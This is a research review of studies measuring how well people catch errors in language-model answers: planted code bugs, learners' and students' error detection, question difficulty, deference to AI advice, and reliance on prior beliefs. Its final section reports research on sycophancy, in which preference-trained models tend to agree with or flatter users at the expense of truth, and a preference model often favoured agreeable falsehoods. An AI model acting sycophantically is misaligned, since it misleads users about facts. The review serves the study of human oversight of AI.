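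OpenAI tested more experienced reviewers in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). The company paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. Other contractors from the same pool, which OpenAI also used for training ChatGPT, then reviewed the code. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each task, and could run the code and consult manuals.

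Models that reviewed the same code caught far more of the planted bugs than people did. The contractors who planted the bugs had to check that a model missed each one in at least one of three attempts, which, if anything, should have favoured the human reviewers. McAleese and colleagues think people scored lower most importantly because they wrote shorter reviews, but also because they sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular library or field and some of the bugs were very hard.

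The first of those reasons reflects response bias as much as ability. A review scored a hit if it mentioned the planted bug, so reviews that listed more problems were more likely to score one. Human reviews listed fewer problems than model reviews, but they also contained far fewer invented bugs and fewer trivial complaints. The gap in bugs caught therefore overstates how much better the models are at telling good code from bad.

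The researchers also looked for naturally occurring errors in ChatGPT training data, most of which was not code. They had a model criticise answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When the model found a problem, they sent the answer and the criticism to another contractor, who agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without seeing any criticism, they lowered the rating by a similar amount for only 6%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first group contained only answers the model had flagged, and a persuasive criticism can lead a reader to see a fault that isn't there. But they suggest that a second person reading an answer without help finds only some of the errors the first reader missed.

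### Learners and students

People who are learning a subject often know too little to check a chatbot's explanation of it. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the lesson topics. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, could also use an online textbook and search engines. They could report a problem by clicking a button under any response, and they earned a small bonus for doing so.

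Participants whose chatbot made errors had, on average, only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). They got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% on the same problems for a control group whose chatbot made no errors. Some participants checked a response only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which gives beginners little protection.

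University students have done much better when their teachers told them to look for errors. In an advanced course on electric power systems at Georgia Tech, Talkington and Molzahn (2025), in *VArsity*, put faulty solutions from ChatGPT into the exams and asked students to find, explain and correct the mistakes that ChatGPT had made on its own. In 2023, GPT-4's solution to a circuit problem contained eleven errors, many of them crude, such as a result a thousand times too large. Of 28 students, 21 found all or nearly all of the errors.

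By 2025, the instructors were using o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. Its solution to a similar problem contained only three errors. The task was to choose components that keep a circuit's power supply efficient as the load varies. o1's design was perfect at the two extremes of the load, but the best design is perfect at two points inside the range, which halves the worst mismatch. Of 30 students, 11 found all three errors, 5 found two, 7 found one and 7 found none. Together they found 50 of a possible 90, or 56%. One student had worked through the problem before reading ChatGPT's solution, got the same wrong answer, and did not know how to continue.

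Students also found errors more easily than they fixed them. In 2023, most of the 28 students found nearly all of GPT-4's mistakes, but 18 did not produce a fully correct solution. OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, solved both circuit problems essentially correctly, so the same exam question would no longer give students errors to find.

### Why the miss rates differ

The table gives the share of errors missed in the five studies that allow such a figure.

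| Who judged | What they judged | Source of the errors | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 lay readers | GPT-3's answers to medical questions | Natural | 87% |
| 177 learners | A statistics chatbot's explanations | Planted | About 85% |
| 20 primary care physicians | AI-drafted replies to patients | Included on purpose | 67% |
| 30 engineering students | o1's solution to an exam problem | Natural | 44% |
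| 12 programmers | GPT-3.5's answers to programming questions | Natural | 39% |

The groups did different tasks under different instructions, so these results don't show that programmers catch errors best and patients worst. The engineering students knew that the solution contained errors, and the programmers had a human answer to compare with each of ChatGPT's. The physicians had many messages to get through.

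Differences between people show up more reliably when everyone does the same task. The clearest example involves an image-reading system, not a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Among the statistics learners, those who had used chatbots less and non-native English speakers were less likely to report errors, while those who trusted the chatbot less reported errors correctly more often.

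The kind of error matters at least as much. The two Georgia Tech classes took the same course with the same instructions, but three quarters of the first class found all or nearly all of the errors, while only 37% of the second class found all of theirs. Part of that drop comes from the stricter standard. Also counting students who found two of the three errors, which could reasonably be called "nearly all", raises the second figure to 53%, still well below 75%. Differences between the students may explain some of the remaining gap, but the most likely cause is that o1 made fewer and subtler mistakes than GPT-4.

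*For the record* points out that errors of omission may be particularly hard to catch because the reader has to notice that something is missing. Errors of logic can sometimes be found by reading closely. In a follow-up to the statistics experiment, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that learners detected more errors involving a logical fallacy when the chatbot wrote less. They did not consult other resources more often, so the improvement probably came from the reading itself.

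Some of the spread in these rates comes only from how the studies counted a caught error. The statistics learners reported about 15% of the errors, but some learners must have doubted the chatbot without pressing the button, or reached the right answer in spite of it. After meeting an error, they still got about 27% of the practice problems right, a little over 40% of the control group's 63% (taking the middle of each range). A physician who noticed an omission in a draft but thought it too minor to fix would also have counted as missing it.

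Another gap in the scoring is that only the lay readers' miss rate comes with a figure for how often they rejected good answers. Without that figure, a miss rate is little evidence of how well people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Suppose the twelve programmers, who missed 39% of incorrect answers, also rejected 39% of the correct ones. Their AUC would be about 0.65, hardly better than that of the lay readers of medical answers. If they rejected only 10% of the correct ones, it would be about 0.87, well above the AUC of the models' own confidence in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

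## How do difficulty and the user's own knowledge limit detection?

To catch a wrong answer, a reader must know something that conflicts with it or have a way to check it. Both become less likely as questions get harder. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether people notice this and adjust. They collected about 4.2 million answers from 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: OpenAI's GPT series up to GPT-4, Meta's LLaMA series, and BigScience's BLOOM. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical text transformations, such as shortening the talks in a conference schedule. The team also ran two surveys of mostly non-expert participants, one on how hard people find such questions and one on whether people can judge the models' answers.

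### People recognise hard questions but still accept the answers

In the difficulty survey, participants judged how hard questions were and tried to solve some themselves. The researchers then identified the features that best matched people's expectations of difficulty, which were the number of carried digits for sums, the number of letters for anagrams, and how little known the city was for geography questions. They converted these features into a difficulty score from 0 to 100, the percentage of people that participants would expect to fail.

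The scores also predicted the models' mistakes. As difficulty rose, the share of correct answers fell in almost every case (BLOOM on addition was the exception). A user who trusted answers to harder questions less would therefore tell right answers from wrong ones better than chance, even without reading them.

Difficulty is a far from perfect sign that an answer is wrong, because the models also failed on easy questions. No LLaMA model got 60% right even at the lowest difficulty, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions.

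In the judging survey, participants read models' outputs and marked each one as correct, incorrect, avoidant or "unsure". Avoidant outputs, such as refusals or irrelevant text, don't answer the question. Zhou and colleagues were most concerned about incorrect answers that participants marked as correct, and found many of them on hard questions. Futurism reported that participants misjudged between 10% and 40% of the answers. Participants also did not reject more answers as the questions got harder, even though more of the answers were wrong.

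That flat rejection rate is worse than it sounds, because users who judged all answers the same way would reject more answers to hard questions, where more are wrong. Suppose a user accepts 80% of correct answers and 50% of incorrect ones, regardless of difficulty. If the model is right on 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones, this user rejects 23% of its answers to easy questions and 41% of its answers to hard ones. If the rate stays flat instead, people must have become either worse at telling right answers from wrong ones on hard questions, or more lenient when they should have been stricter.

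Zhou and colleagues call this over-reliance, a term that fits lenient readers better than readers who can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The "unsure" option gives some support to this interpretation because participants who couldn't judge a hard answer didn't have to guess, though people can be wrong about whether they're able to judge.

### Solving a problem and checking an answer

The researchers also looked for safe regions, meaning ranges of difficulty in which the model rarely errs and people catch the errors it does make. They found one for easy sums and a wider one for anagrams, and they attribute this to how easy those answers are to check. The examples in the table come from their questions, with the difficulty score in brackets.

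| Task | Example | What a check involves | Safe region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 24,427 + 7,120 (35) | Doing the sum again | Easy sums only |
| Anagrams | Unscramble "ngiotuq" (50) | Ticking off seven letters | A wider range |
| Geography | Most populous city less than 27 km from Toronto (92) | A map and population figures | None |
| Science | Speed of light in moving glass, as seen from the laboratory (72) | Knowing or working out the physics | None |
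| Text transformation | Alphabetical list of the drugs a patient takes (65) | Comparing the list with the whole medical history | None |

Anagrams can be hard to solve, but they are easy to check. Given the answer "quoting", a reader only has to confirm that it is a word and uses the right letters. The same is true of a 16-letter anagram with a difficulty score of 97, though checking off the letters takes longer. Sums, by contrast, get harder to check as they get harder to solve. A reader can quickly spot a wrong last digit, but has to do most of the addition to rule out a mistake in the middle.

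On the geography questions, thinking harder doesn't help a reader who doesn't know the towns around Toronto. For the drug list, however, the patient's history contains everything a reader needs to check the answer. The history also mentions aspirin, ibuprofen and metformin, which the patient must not take or has reacted badly to, so a careless list could include them. Finding such a mistake requires little medical knowledge but a lot of patience. Many of the text tasks are similar, and participants had no safe region on those either.

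A check can fail because the reader lacks a fact or because checking takes too much work. The work involved was often the obstacle for the programmers who judged ChatGPT's answers to Stack Overflow questions.

### What later models change

Zhou and colleagues did not test models that use outside tools or reason at length before answering. A researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain also pointed out that the study left out GPT-4o and o1. The failures on easy questions are probably the most dated part of the study. In one example, a model fails when told to "Add 3913 and 92", a mistake that a system with a calculator would be unlikely to make. The results on human judges should stay relevant for longer, because checking an anagram takes the same steps whichever model solved it.

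A refusal wastes a user's time, but it doesn't leave them with a wrong answer to detect. The paper found that early models often avoided questions, producing text that nobody could mistake for an answer. Larger models, and models trained to follow instructions, replaced much of this with plausible wrong answers, and GPT-4 hardly ever avoided a question. Models also didn't reliably avoid harder questions more often than easier ones.

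A small test from July 2026 suggests that this problem persists with models newer than those in the study. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked three commercial models what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. She drives a blue 2008 Toyota Aygo. GPT-5.5 answered that she rides a scooter, Gemini 3.5 Flash that she has no car and sometimes travels in her ex-husband's Fiat Multipla, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 that she drives a 2016 Toyota Auris, citing a database of cars in films. None declined to answer. The same models were often right about five other details of the film, so a user who had asked about those first would have had good reason to trust the answer about the vehicle.

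In *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?*, Moros-Daval (2025) proposes creating the missing safe region by having models reply "I don't know" whenever their confidence falls below a threshold, such as 80%. Developers would take into account how hard people find the question when setting the threshold. Users could then expect either a correct answer or no answer to simple questions. Moros-Daval, one of Zhou's co-authors, shows how different thresholds change a LLaMA model's results on arithmetic, but has not tested the idea on users.

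### Real expertise and felt expertise

Most people in these surveys were judging answers on subjects they knew little about. A rough calculation shows how much of their difficulty ignorance alone could explain. Suppose a user either knows the answer to a question or has no idea. On the questions they know, they always recognise whether the model is right. To every other answer they give the same middling confidence. Let k be the share of questions they know. A pair of one correct and one incorrect answer is a tie only if the user knows neither question, so

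AUC = 1 − (1 − k)² / 2.

Untrained online workers score 35% on four-option exam questions, which means they know about 13% of the answers if they guess the rest. The formula then gives an AUC of 0.62. For GPT-3.5's answers, the result is almost the same if users know the answers only to questions that the model also got right. The participants who read GPT-3.5's and PaLM2's explanations had AUCs of 0.59 and 0.60.

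The users did about as well as could be expected with so little knowledge. Real people also have hunches and partial knowledge, which should have put them somewhat above 0.62, so persuasive explanations may have hurt their performance. But their result doesn't imply that they were careless.

The formula also suggests how much expertise should help. Someone who could get 50% of the questions right alone knows about a third of the answers and guesses the rest, which gives a predicted AUC of 0.78. Participants who expected to score above 50% reached only 0.60 with GPT-3.5, hardly better than those who expected less. Without a test of their knowledge, we can't tell whether they knew less than they thought or knew the answers but deferred to the model.

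How much people think they know about a subject also affects how well they say they can spot errors. Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025), in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, interviewed 25 people about ChatGPT. Most said they could judge its accuracy on subjects they knew, and others said they relied on outside checks. Their claim to judge accuracy is plausible, but interviews are weak evidence for it because people can't report the errors they missed.

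Stronger evidence requires a measure of knowledge that doesn't rely on self-assessment. The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues compared radiologists by experience, but years of experience only indirectly measure what someone knows about a particular case.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) had participants solve reasoning puzzles with an AI assistant that sometimes gave wrong answers, then take a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems. In the first of three experiments, participants who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly twice the odds of solving a puzzle on which the assistant was wrong. Among those who had consulted the assistant, the same difference in score was associated with about three-quarters lower odds of following wrong advice.

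Trust in AI mattered at least as much. One standard deviation more trust cut the odds of solving those puzzles by nearly two thirds and more than tripled the odds of following the wrong advice. In the second experiment, trust still predicted whether people followed the assistant, but fluid intelligence did not. However, that analysis pooled right and wrong advice. People with higher fluid intelligence should follow right advice and reject wrong advice, so the two tendencies could have cancelled out.

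Fluid intelligence matters for puzzles, but it is not knowledge of medicine or law. A proper test of expertise would quiz people on a subject before they judged a model's answers about it, then compare how well people at each level of knowledge told correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Puzzles that people could have solved

Someone who accepts a wrong answer may be unable to find the mistake or may not have looked for it. The experiments by Shaw and Nave help separate these explanations, because many participants could have solved the puzzles alone. The puzzles came from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of short problems with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents. One addition is enough to find the mistake,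 because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 359 people. Of these, 121 worked without AI, and the other 238 could consult ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the correct answer to some puzzles and a wrong answer to others, each with a short rationale. The wrong answers were chosen to match what many people would have thought anyway.

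Without AI, participants solved 45.8% of the puzzles. With the chatbot available, they solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Because access was assigned at random, the drop from 45.8% to 31.5% measures the harm done by the wrong advice, which is about three in ten of the puzzles people would otherwise have solved. On those puzzles, at least, participants were able to find the right answer but either didn't work it out or did and then deferred to the chatbot. Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender".

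News coverage made the effect look larger. Tangermann (2026), in *Alarming Study Finds That Most People Just Do What ChatGPT Tells Them*, reported that participants followed wrong advice 79.8% of the time in an experiment with 359 people. A third of them had no chatbot, and the others chose to consult it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. The 79.8% covers only those puzzles. Across all the puzzles where wrong advice was available, people followed it about 42% of the time. The 79.8% is also hard to interpret by itself, since people may have asked for help mainly with the puzzles they couldn't solve.

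The third experiment, with 450 online participants, tested whether people would do better if they had a reason to try. For each correct answer, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery, and after each puzzle they learned whether they had got it right. The rest received neither bonuses nor feedback.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice, when consulted | 87.6% | 92.2% |
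| Followed wrong advice, when consulted | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Solved the puzzle with no AI available | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Solved the puzzle with wrong advice available | 30.7% | 45.5% |

If following the advice counts as accepting it, the bell-curve formula gives AUCs for the first two rows of about 0.59 without the bonus and feedback and 0.81 with them. Participants also followed right advice slightly more often with the bonus and feedback, so they had not simply become more suspicious. On these puzzles, much of the poor detection came from a lack of effort that motivation could reverse.

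It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the money, because these participants also got feedback showing that the chatbot was often wrong. People in the other group had to notice this for themselves. Even with both money and feedback, participants followed more than half of the chatbot's wrong advice when they had asked for it, and they scored 19 points lower with the chatbot available than working alone. They were also about as confident in their answers when the chatbot had been wrong as when it had been right.

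Users need time as well as willingness to check an answer. In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed wrong advice slightly more often than right advice (72% vs. 67%), while participants without a time limit followed right advice slightly more often (80% vs. 75%). The difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

### Film questions that few people could answer

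Marcoccia and colleagues set a harder task in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about visual details in films, including the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some had access to advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that got these questions wrong almost every time. The errors were the model's own, but the researchers had picked the questions to produce them.

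In the first experiment, 314 people took part. Those without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult the model declined 6%. The live model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 new people, using stored copies of the model's wrong answers. This time, people without AI declined 44% of the questions and those with it declined 3%.

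In the remaining three experiments, with 812, 843 and 853 people, half of the participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside every question. The table gives shares of the six questions.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
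|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI answered nearly every question but got far fewer right. They were also much more confident than people without AI. In the third experiment, the only one that measured confidence, the average without money at stake was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without. In the fifth experiment, participants could decline every question without losing money, but an average participant with AI and money at stake would have lost about 39 cents over the six questions, compared with 4 cents for one without AI.

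Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgement but not their capacity to do so. The effect of money partly supports this. Participants with money at stake asked for advice less often and got more answers right. In the fourth experiment, they asked for it on an average of 4.5 of six questions instead of 5.3. But the money closed only about a third of the gap in correct answers between people with and without AI in the fourth and fifth experiments, and only about a tenth in the third. Larger sums might have closed more of it. For many participants, though, the rest of the gap may have come from not knowing the answer, since people can't work out a fact such as the colour of a cartoon turtle by concentrating.

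The researchers also argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation, since the advice was nearly always wrong. But participants received no feedback, so they did not know this, and their experience of chatbots on other questions may well have been good. Someone who believes that an AI is right 70% of the time can expect to earn 4 cents by giving its answer and nothing by declining. Replacing one's own guess with the AI's answer is also reasonable if the guess is shaky, as most were, judging by the average confidence of 30 without AI. The belief was false in this case, but people could act on it without their judgement having collapsed.

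Some of the fall in declined answers may have come from participants who were rushing through the survey for its 30-pence fee. The researchers counted blank responses and random typing as declining to answer. Such a participant would have left a blank without AI but could copy down an answer with it, without considering what they knew in either case.

The film questions were much harder than the puzzles for those who did try. People without AI got just over a quarter right, even though the marking was generous enough to accept "a car" for Monica's Toyota. The researchers did not record whether participants looked anything up. A still from *Bend It Like Beckham* would have shown the colour of the uniform, and by July 2026 other chatbots could answer most of the questions. Someone who asked all three commercial models about Monica's car would have got three different wrong answers, and that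 disagreement would have been a good reason to write "I don't know".

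## Do users judge an answer by whether it matches what they already believed?

Users probably do judge an answer largely by whether it matches their existing beliefs. Someone who has an answer in mind can compare it with the model's, and someone who has none can trust the model's answer. If users did nothing else, their success in catching errors would depend on their *prior belief*, meaning what they thought the answer was before they saw the model's, and how confident they were. The rest of the response would hardly matter, which would explain why full explanations helped participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study so little. However, the evidence is indirect, because researchers have mostly recorded or inferred people's prior beliefs instead of varying them at random.

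### What agreement alone would achieve

Suppose a user answers each question before seeing the model's answer. The user then has high confidence in the model's answer if the two match and low confidence if they differ. Let a be the probability that the user's own answer is right, and k the number of options. Assume that the user is right or wrong independently of the model and that wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options.

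When the model is right, the answers match if the user is right too, which has probability a. When the model is wrong, they match only if the user is also wrong and has picked the same one of the k − 1 wrong options, which has probability (1 − a)/(k − 1). With only two levels of confidence, the AUC is ½(1 + H − F), where H and F are the shares of correct and incorrect answers that get high confidence. So

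AUC = ½[1 + a − (1 − a)/(k − 1)].

With two options, the formula gives a. With four options and a = 0.35, the untrained online workers' score on exam questions, it gives about 0.57, slightly below the 0.59 to 0.60 that Steyvers and colleagues measured. Trivia questions have no options, so a person's wrong answer rarely matches the model's wrong answer by chance, and the formula approaches (1 + a)/2. Someone who knew 18% of the answers would reach 0.59, the figure for readers of GPT-4o-mini's answers. This arithmetic is only illustrative, because nobody recorded what these participants believed beforehand.

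Very different habits can lead to the same AUC. Suppose, as before, that the online workers know 13% of the answers and guess the rest.

| What the user does | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts only answers that match their own answer or guess | 35% | 22% | 0.57 |
| Accepts everything except answers they know to be wrong | 100% | 87% | 0.57 |

The earlier calculation assumed that users gave middling confidence to every answer they couldn't judge, and it produced an AUC of 0.62. The measured AUCs are between 0.57 and 0.62, so they fit a mixture of these habits, but we can't tell from them which one people follow.

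People's final choices give a better indication. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. By the same arithmetic, they would have matched the model on just under 30% of the questions if they had always kept their own answer, and on about 93% if they had overridden the model only when they knew better. So participants deferred a great deal, but they also overrode the model on questions where they didn't know the answer. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, whereas someone who overrides only from knowledge is right every time, so many of them must have been acting on hunches.

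### Shared difficulty and shared misconceptions

The calculation's least realistic assumption is that users and models are right or wrong independently. Questions that are hard for people are often hard for models too, which makes agreement slightly more informative. If users are right on 40% of the questions the model gets right and 29% of those it gets wrong, the AUC for matching rises from 0.57 to 0.58.

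Judging an answer by whether it matches one's own is even less reliable when people and the model tend to make the same mistakes, because the model's wrong answers then look familiar and correct. On four-option questions that users get right 35% of the time, about a third of users' wrong answers would match the model's wrong answer by chance. If that share reaches 54%, matching works no better than guessing, and above 54% it works worse (AUC below 0.5).

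When a question has only two options, all wrong answers are the same, so users who judge an answer by whether it matches their own will have an AUC below 0.5 if they are right less than half the time. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) used two-option questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test had answered correctly. One asked whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young. The correct answer is no, because echidnas also lay eggs. When participants saw an answer with no explanation or sources, they agreed with 78.2% of the wrong answers and 67.2% of the right ones, which gives an AUC of 0.445. They were also more confident in their final choice when the model was wrong.

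Matching alone can't produce these rates. Someone who agreed with 78% of wrong answers by matching would be wrong on 78% of the questions, and so would agree with only 22% of the right answers. A mixture of matching and deferring could produce them. If participants deferred on 45% of the questions and compared answers on the rest, where their own beliefs were right 40% of the time, they would agree with 67% of right answers and 78% of wrong ones. Two adjustable numbers can easily fit two rates, so the fit is weak evidence for this explanation, though the 40% is consistent with the pilot test. Kim and colleagues attribute the higher agreement with wrong answers to their choice of questions, and it isn't evidence that people generally trust wrong answers more than right ones.

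### Answering if you know and deferring if you don't

A mixture of knowledge and deference may also explain an encouraging result from 2022. Bowman and colleagues reported that people who discussed difficult questions with a language model got more of them right than either the people or the model did alone. They suggested that participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts.

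*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the conversations and found that longer ones were associated with worse results. On the MMLU exam questions, participants who reached the right answer sent an average of 4.5 messages, while those who reached a wrong one sent 5.6. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Participants who sent more than one message were also less likely to be right than those who sent one or none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

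Users who answer the questions they know and copy the model on the rest can score higher than both the model and themselves working alone, without any skill at judging answers. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on four-option questions and a user knows 20% of the answers. The user would score 40% by guessing on the rest, but 68% by copying the model. This user catches the model's errors only on questions they could have answered without it. The advantage also shrinks as models improve, because there are fewer questions that the user can answer and the model can't.

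The number of messages is a poor substitute for a record of what people believed, because hard questions would lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, whatever strategy people used. On a reading-comprehension test from the same experiment, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages whether they ended up right or wrong. Short conversations also didn't go with better results in Recchia and colleagues' own experiment, which covered subjects they expected participants to know little about. The rule is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for the MMLU result.

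### Experiments that recorded beliefs first

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) recorded what participants believed before they talked to a language model. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with a model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular option, and answered those five again.

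In a preliminary test, 90 students got 47% of the questions right, slightly below chance. If people judge a claim only by their own beliefs, they should be unable to tell true claims from false ones on such questions, and this is roughly what happened. Arguing for the truth gave the model an advantage only when participants were already very confident in their initial answer. One likely reason is that confident participants more often knew something they could test the argument against.

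When participants saw only a hint, such as "the correct answer is A", correct hints had no advantage over incorrect ones. This counts against the simplest version of the agreement hypothesis, that people only check whether the final answer matches theirs. It suggests that people who know something about a question can also use that knowledge to examine an argument. Palod and colleagues found a similar pattern with science and mathematics problems. Before each answer, they asked participants whether they knew the solution. The model's written-out reasoning, or a summary of it, seemed to help most on problems participants were familiar with.

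People without such knowledge can find it hard to recognise even a model that is always wrong. When Jones and colleagues told participants the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently right model persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without this feedback, the right model persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. The researchers treat the two models as equally persuasive in this case, so the difference may be due to chance. Either way, participants' own beliefs were too unreliable for them to tell which kind of model they had.

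Prior beliefs can also make people reject correct answers. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, a 2025 study, includes a fact-checking task in which the AI was always right. Participants' answers matched the AI's 63.3% of the time before they saw its answer and 80.0% of the time afterwards. In the remaining 20% of cases, they rejected a correct answer. If nobody who started out right changed their mind, participants kept a wrong belief in slightly more than half of the cases where they had one. The task can't measure whether participants can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, because the AI never gave an incorrect one.

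### Familiar topics and trusted chatbots

Feeling familiar with a topic, as distinct from knowing the answer, may not help people judge whether a chatbot is right. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gave 199 people six four-option questions, each with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. Each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones. They could question the chatbot further, search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

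After each question, participants rated how familiar they were with the topic and how difficult they thought the question was for the chatbot. At the end, they rated their general trust in chatbots. The table shows how the odds of agreeing with the chatbot changed with each one-standard-deviation increase in a rating, holding the other measures constant.

| Higher rating for | Odds of agreeing with right answers | Odds of agreeing with wrong answers |
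|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with the topic | 1.4 times as high | 1.5 times as high |
| Trust in chatbots | 1.7 times as high | 2.0 times as high |
| Difficulty for the chatbot | 0.21 times as high | 0.15 times as high |

Familiarity increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, so it worked like a bias towards accepting, whereas real knowledge would reduce agreement with wrong answers. Trust also increased agreement with both, while doubts about whether the chatbot could handle the question made people reject both more often. A warm, enthusiastic style seems to have had a similar effect to trust. Yazan and colleagues emphasise that it increased agreement with wrong answers, but the estimated increase for right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed statistical significance. Knowledge of how chatbots work was more useful, as it was associated with better accuracy when the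 chatbot was wrong and no clear difference when it was right.

The choice of wrong answers may explain why familiarity didn't help. The researchers used the most common misleading answer they found in search results. One question asked which non-primates were first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer is bottlenose dolphins, in 2001, but the chatbot answered elephants, because a 2006 study of Asian elephants became more famous. Someone who had read a little about the subject might well remember the elephants and accept the chatbot's answer because it matched this shared misconception, as the agreement hypothesis would predict.

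Participants rated their familiarity with the topic and the difficulty of the question after reading the chatbot's answer and choosing their own, so another explanation is that their choices influenced the ratings. Accepting the answer may have made the topic feel more familiar, and rejecting it gave participants a reason to call the question difficult for a chatbot. The researchers also didn't ask what participants believed beforehand, so the table can't show how often an answer matched a prior belief.

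People's behavior before they settled on an answer is more reliable evidence. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether people visited ordinary websites to check. If wrong answers had clashed with people's beliefs more often than right ones, people should have checked the wrong ones more often. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited such sites for all six questions and 63 for none. People with less trust in chatbots were much more likely to visit them. People who visited more sites were not more accurate, although those who tended to consult other AI tools got more questions right.

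### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

If people judge answers by their own beliefs, they should prefer a wrong answer that agrees with them to a correct one that doesn't. Models trained on such preferences could become *sycophantic*, tending to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of the truth. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in 15,000 pairs of responses from a collection that Anthropic had used for training. They had GPT-4 describe each pair in terms of 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which response people preferred. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful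 responses.

Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they generated a response that convincingly agreed with the misconception and another that corrected it and explained why it was wrong. Five online workers chose between the two without access to the internet or any other way to check facts. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, meaning those that the language model Claude 2 rated as more likely to be true.

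The workers in this experiment were not the users who had stated the misconceptions, so their choices don't show that people reward agreement with their own beliefs. Some workers may have believed the misconceptions, particularly the harder ones, but the researchers didn't ask. The paper's most striking figures come from a *preference model*, which developers train to predict people's choices, rather than from people. The model scored the agreeable falsehood above a bare correction 95% of the time. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the falsehood above a full explanation 45% of the time.

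A more recent paper, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), found only a weak preference for agreement in three collections of human choices, including the one from Anthropic. It used a language model to judge how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable response exceeded the share in which they chose the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's collection, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. In all three, the most common result was that both responses agreed with the user equally.

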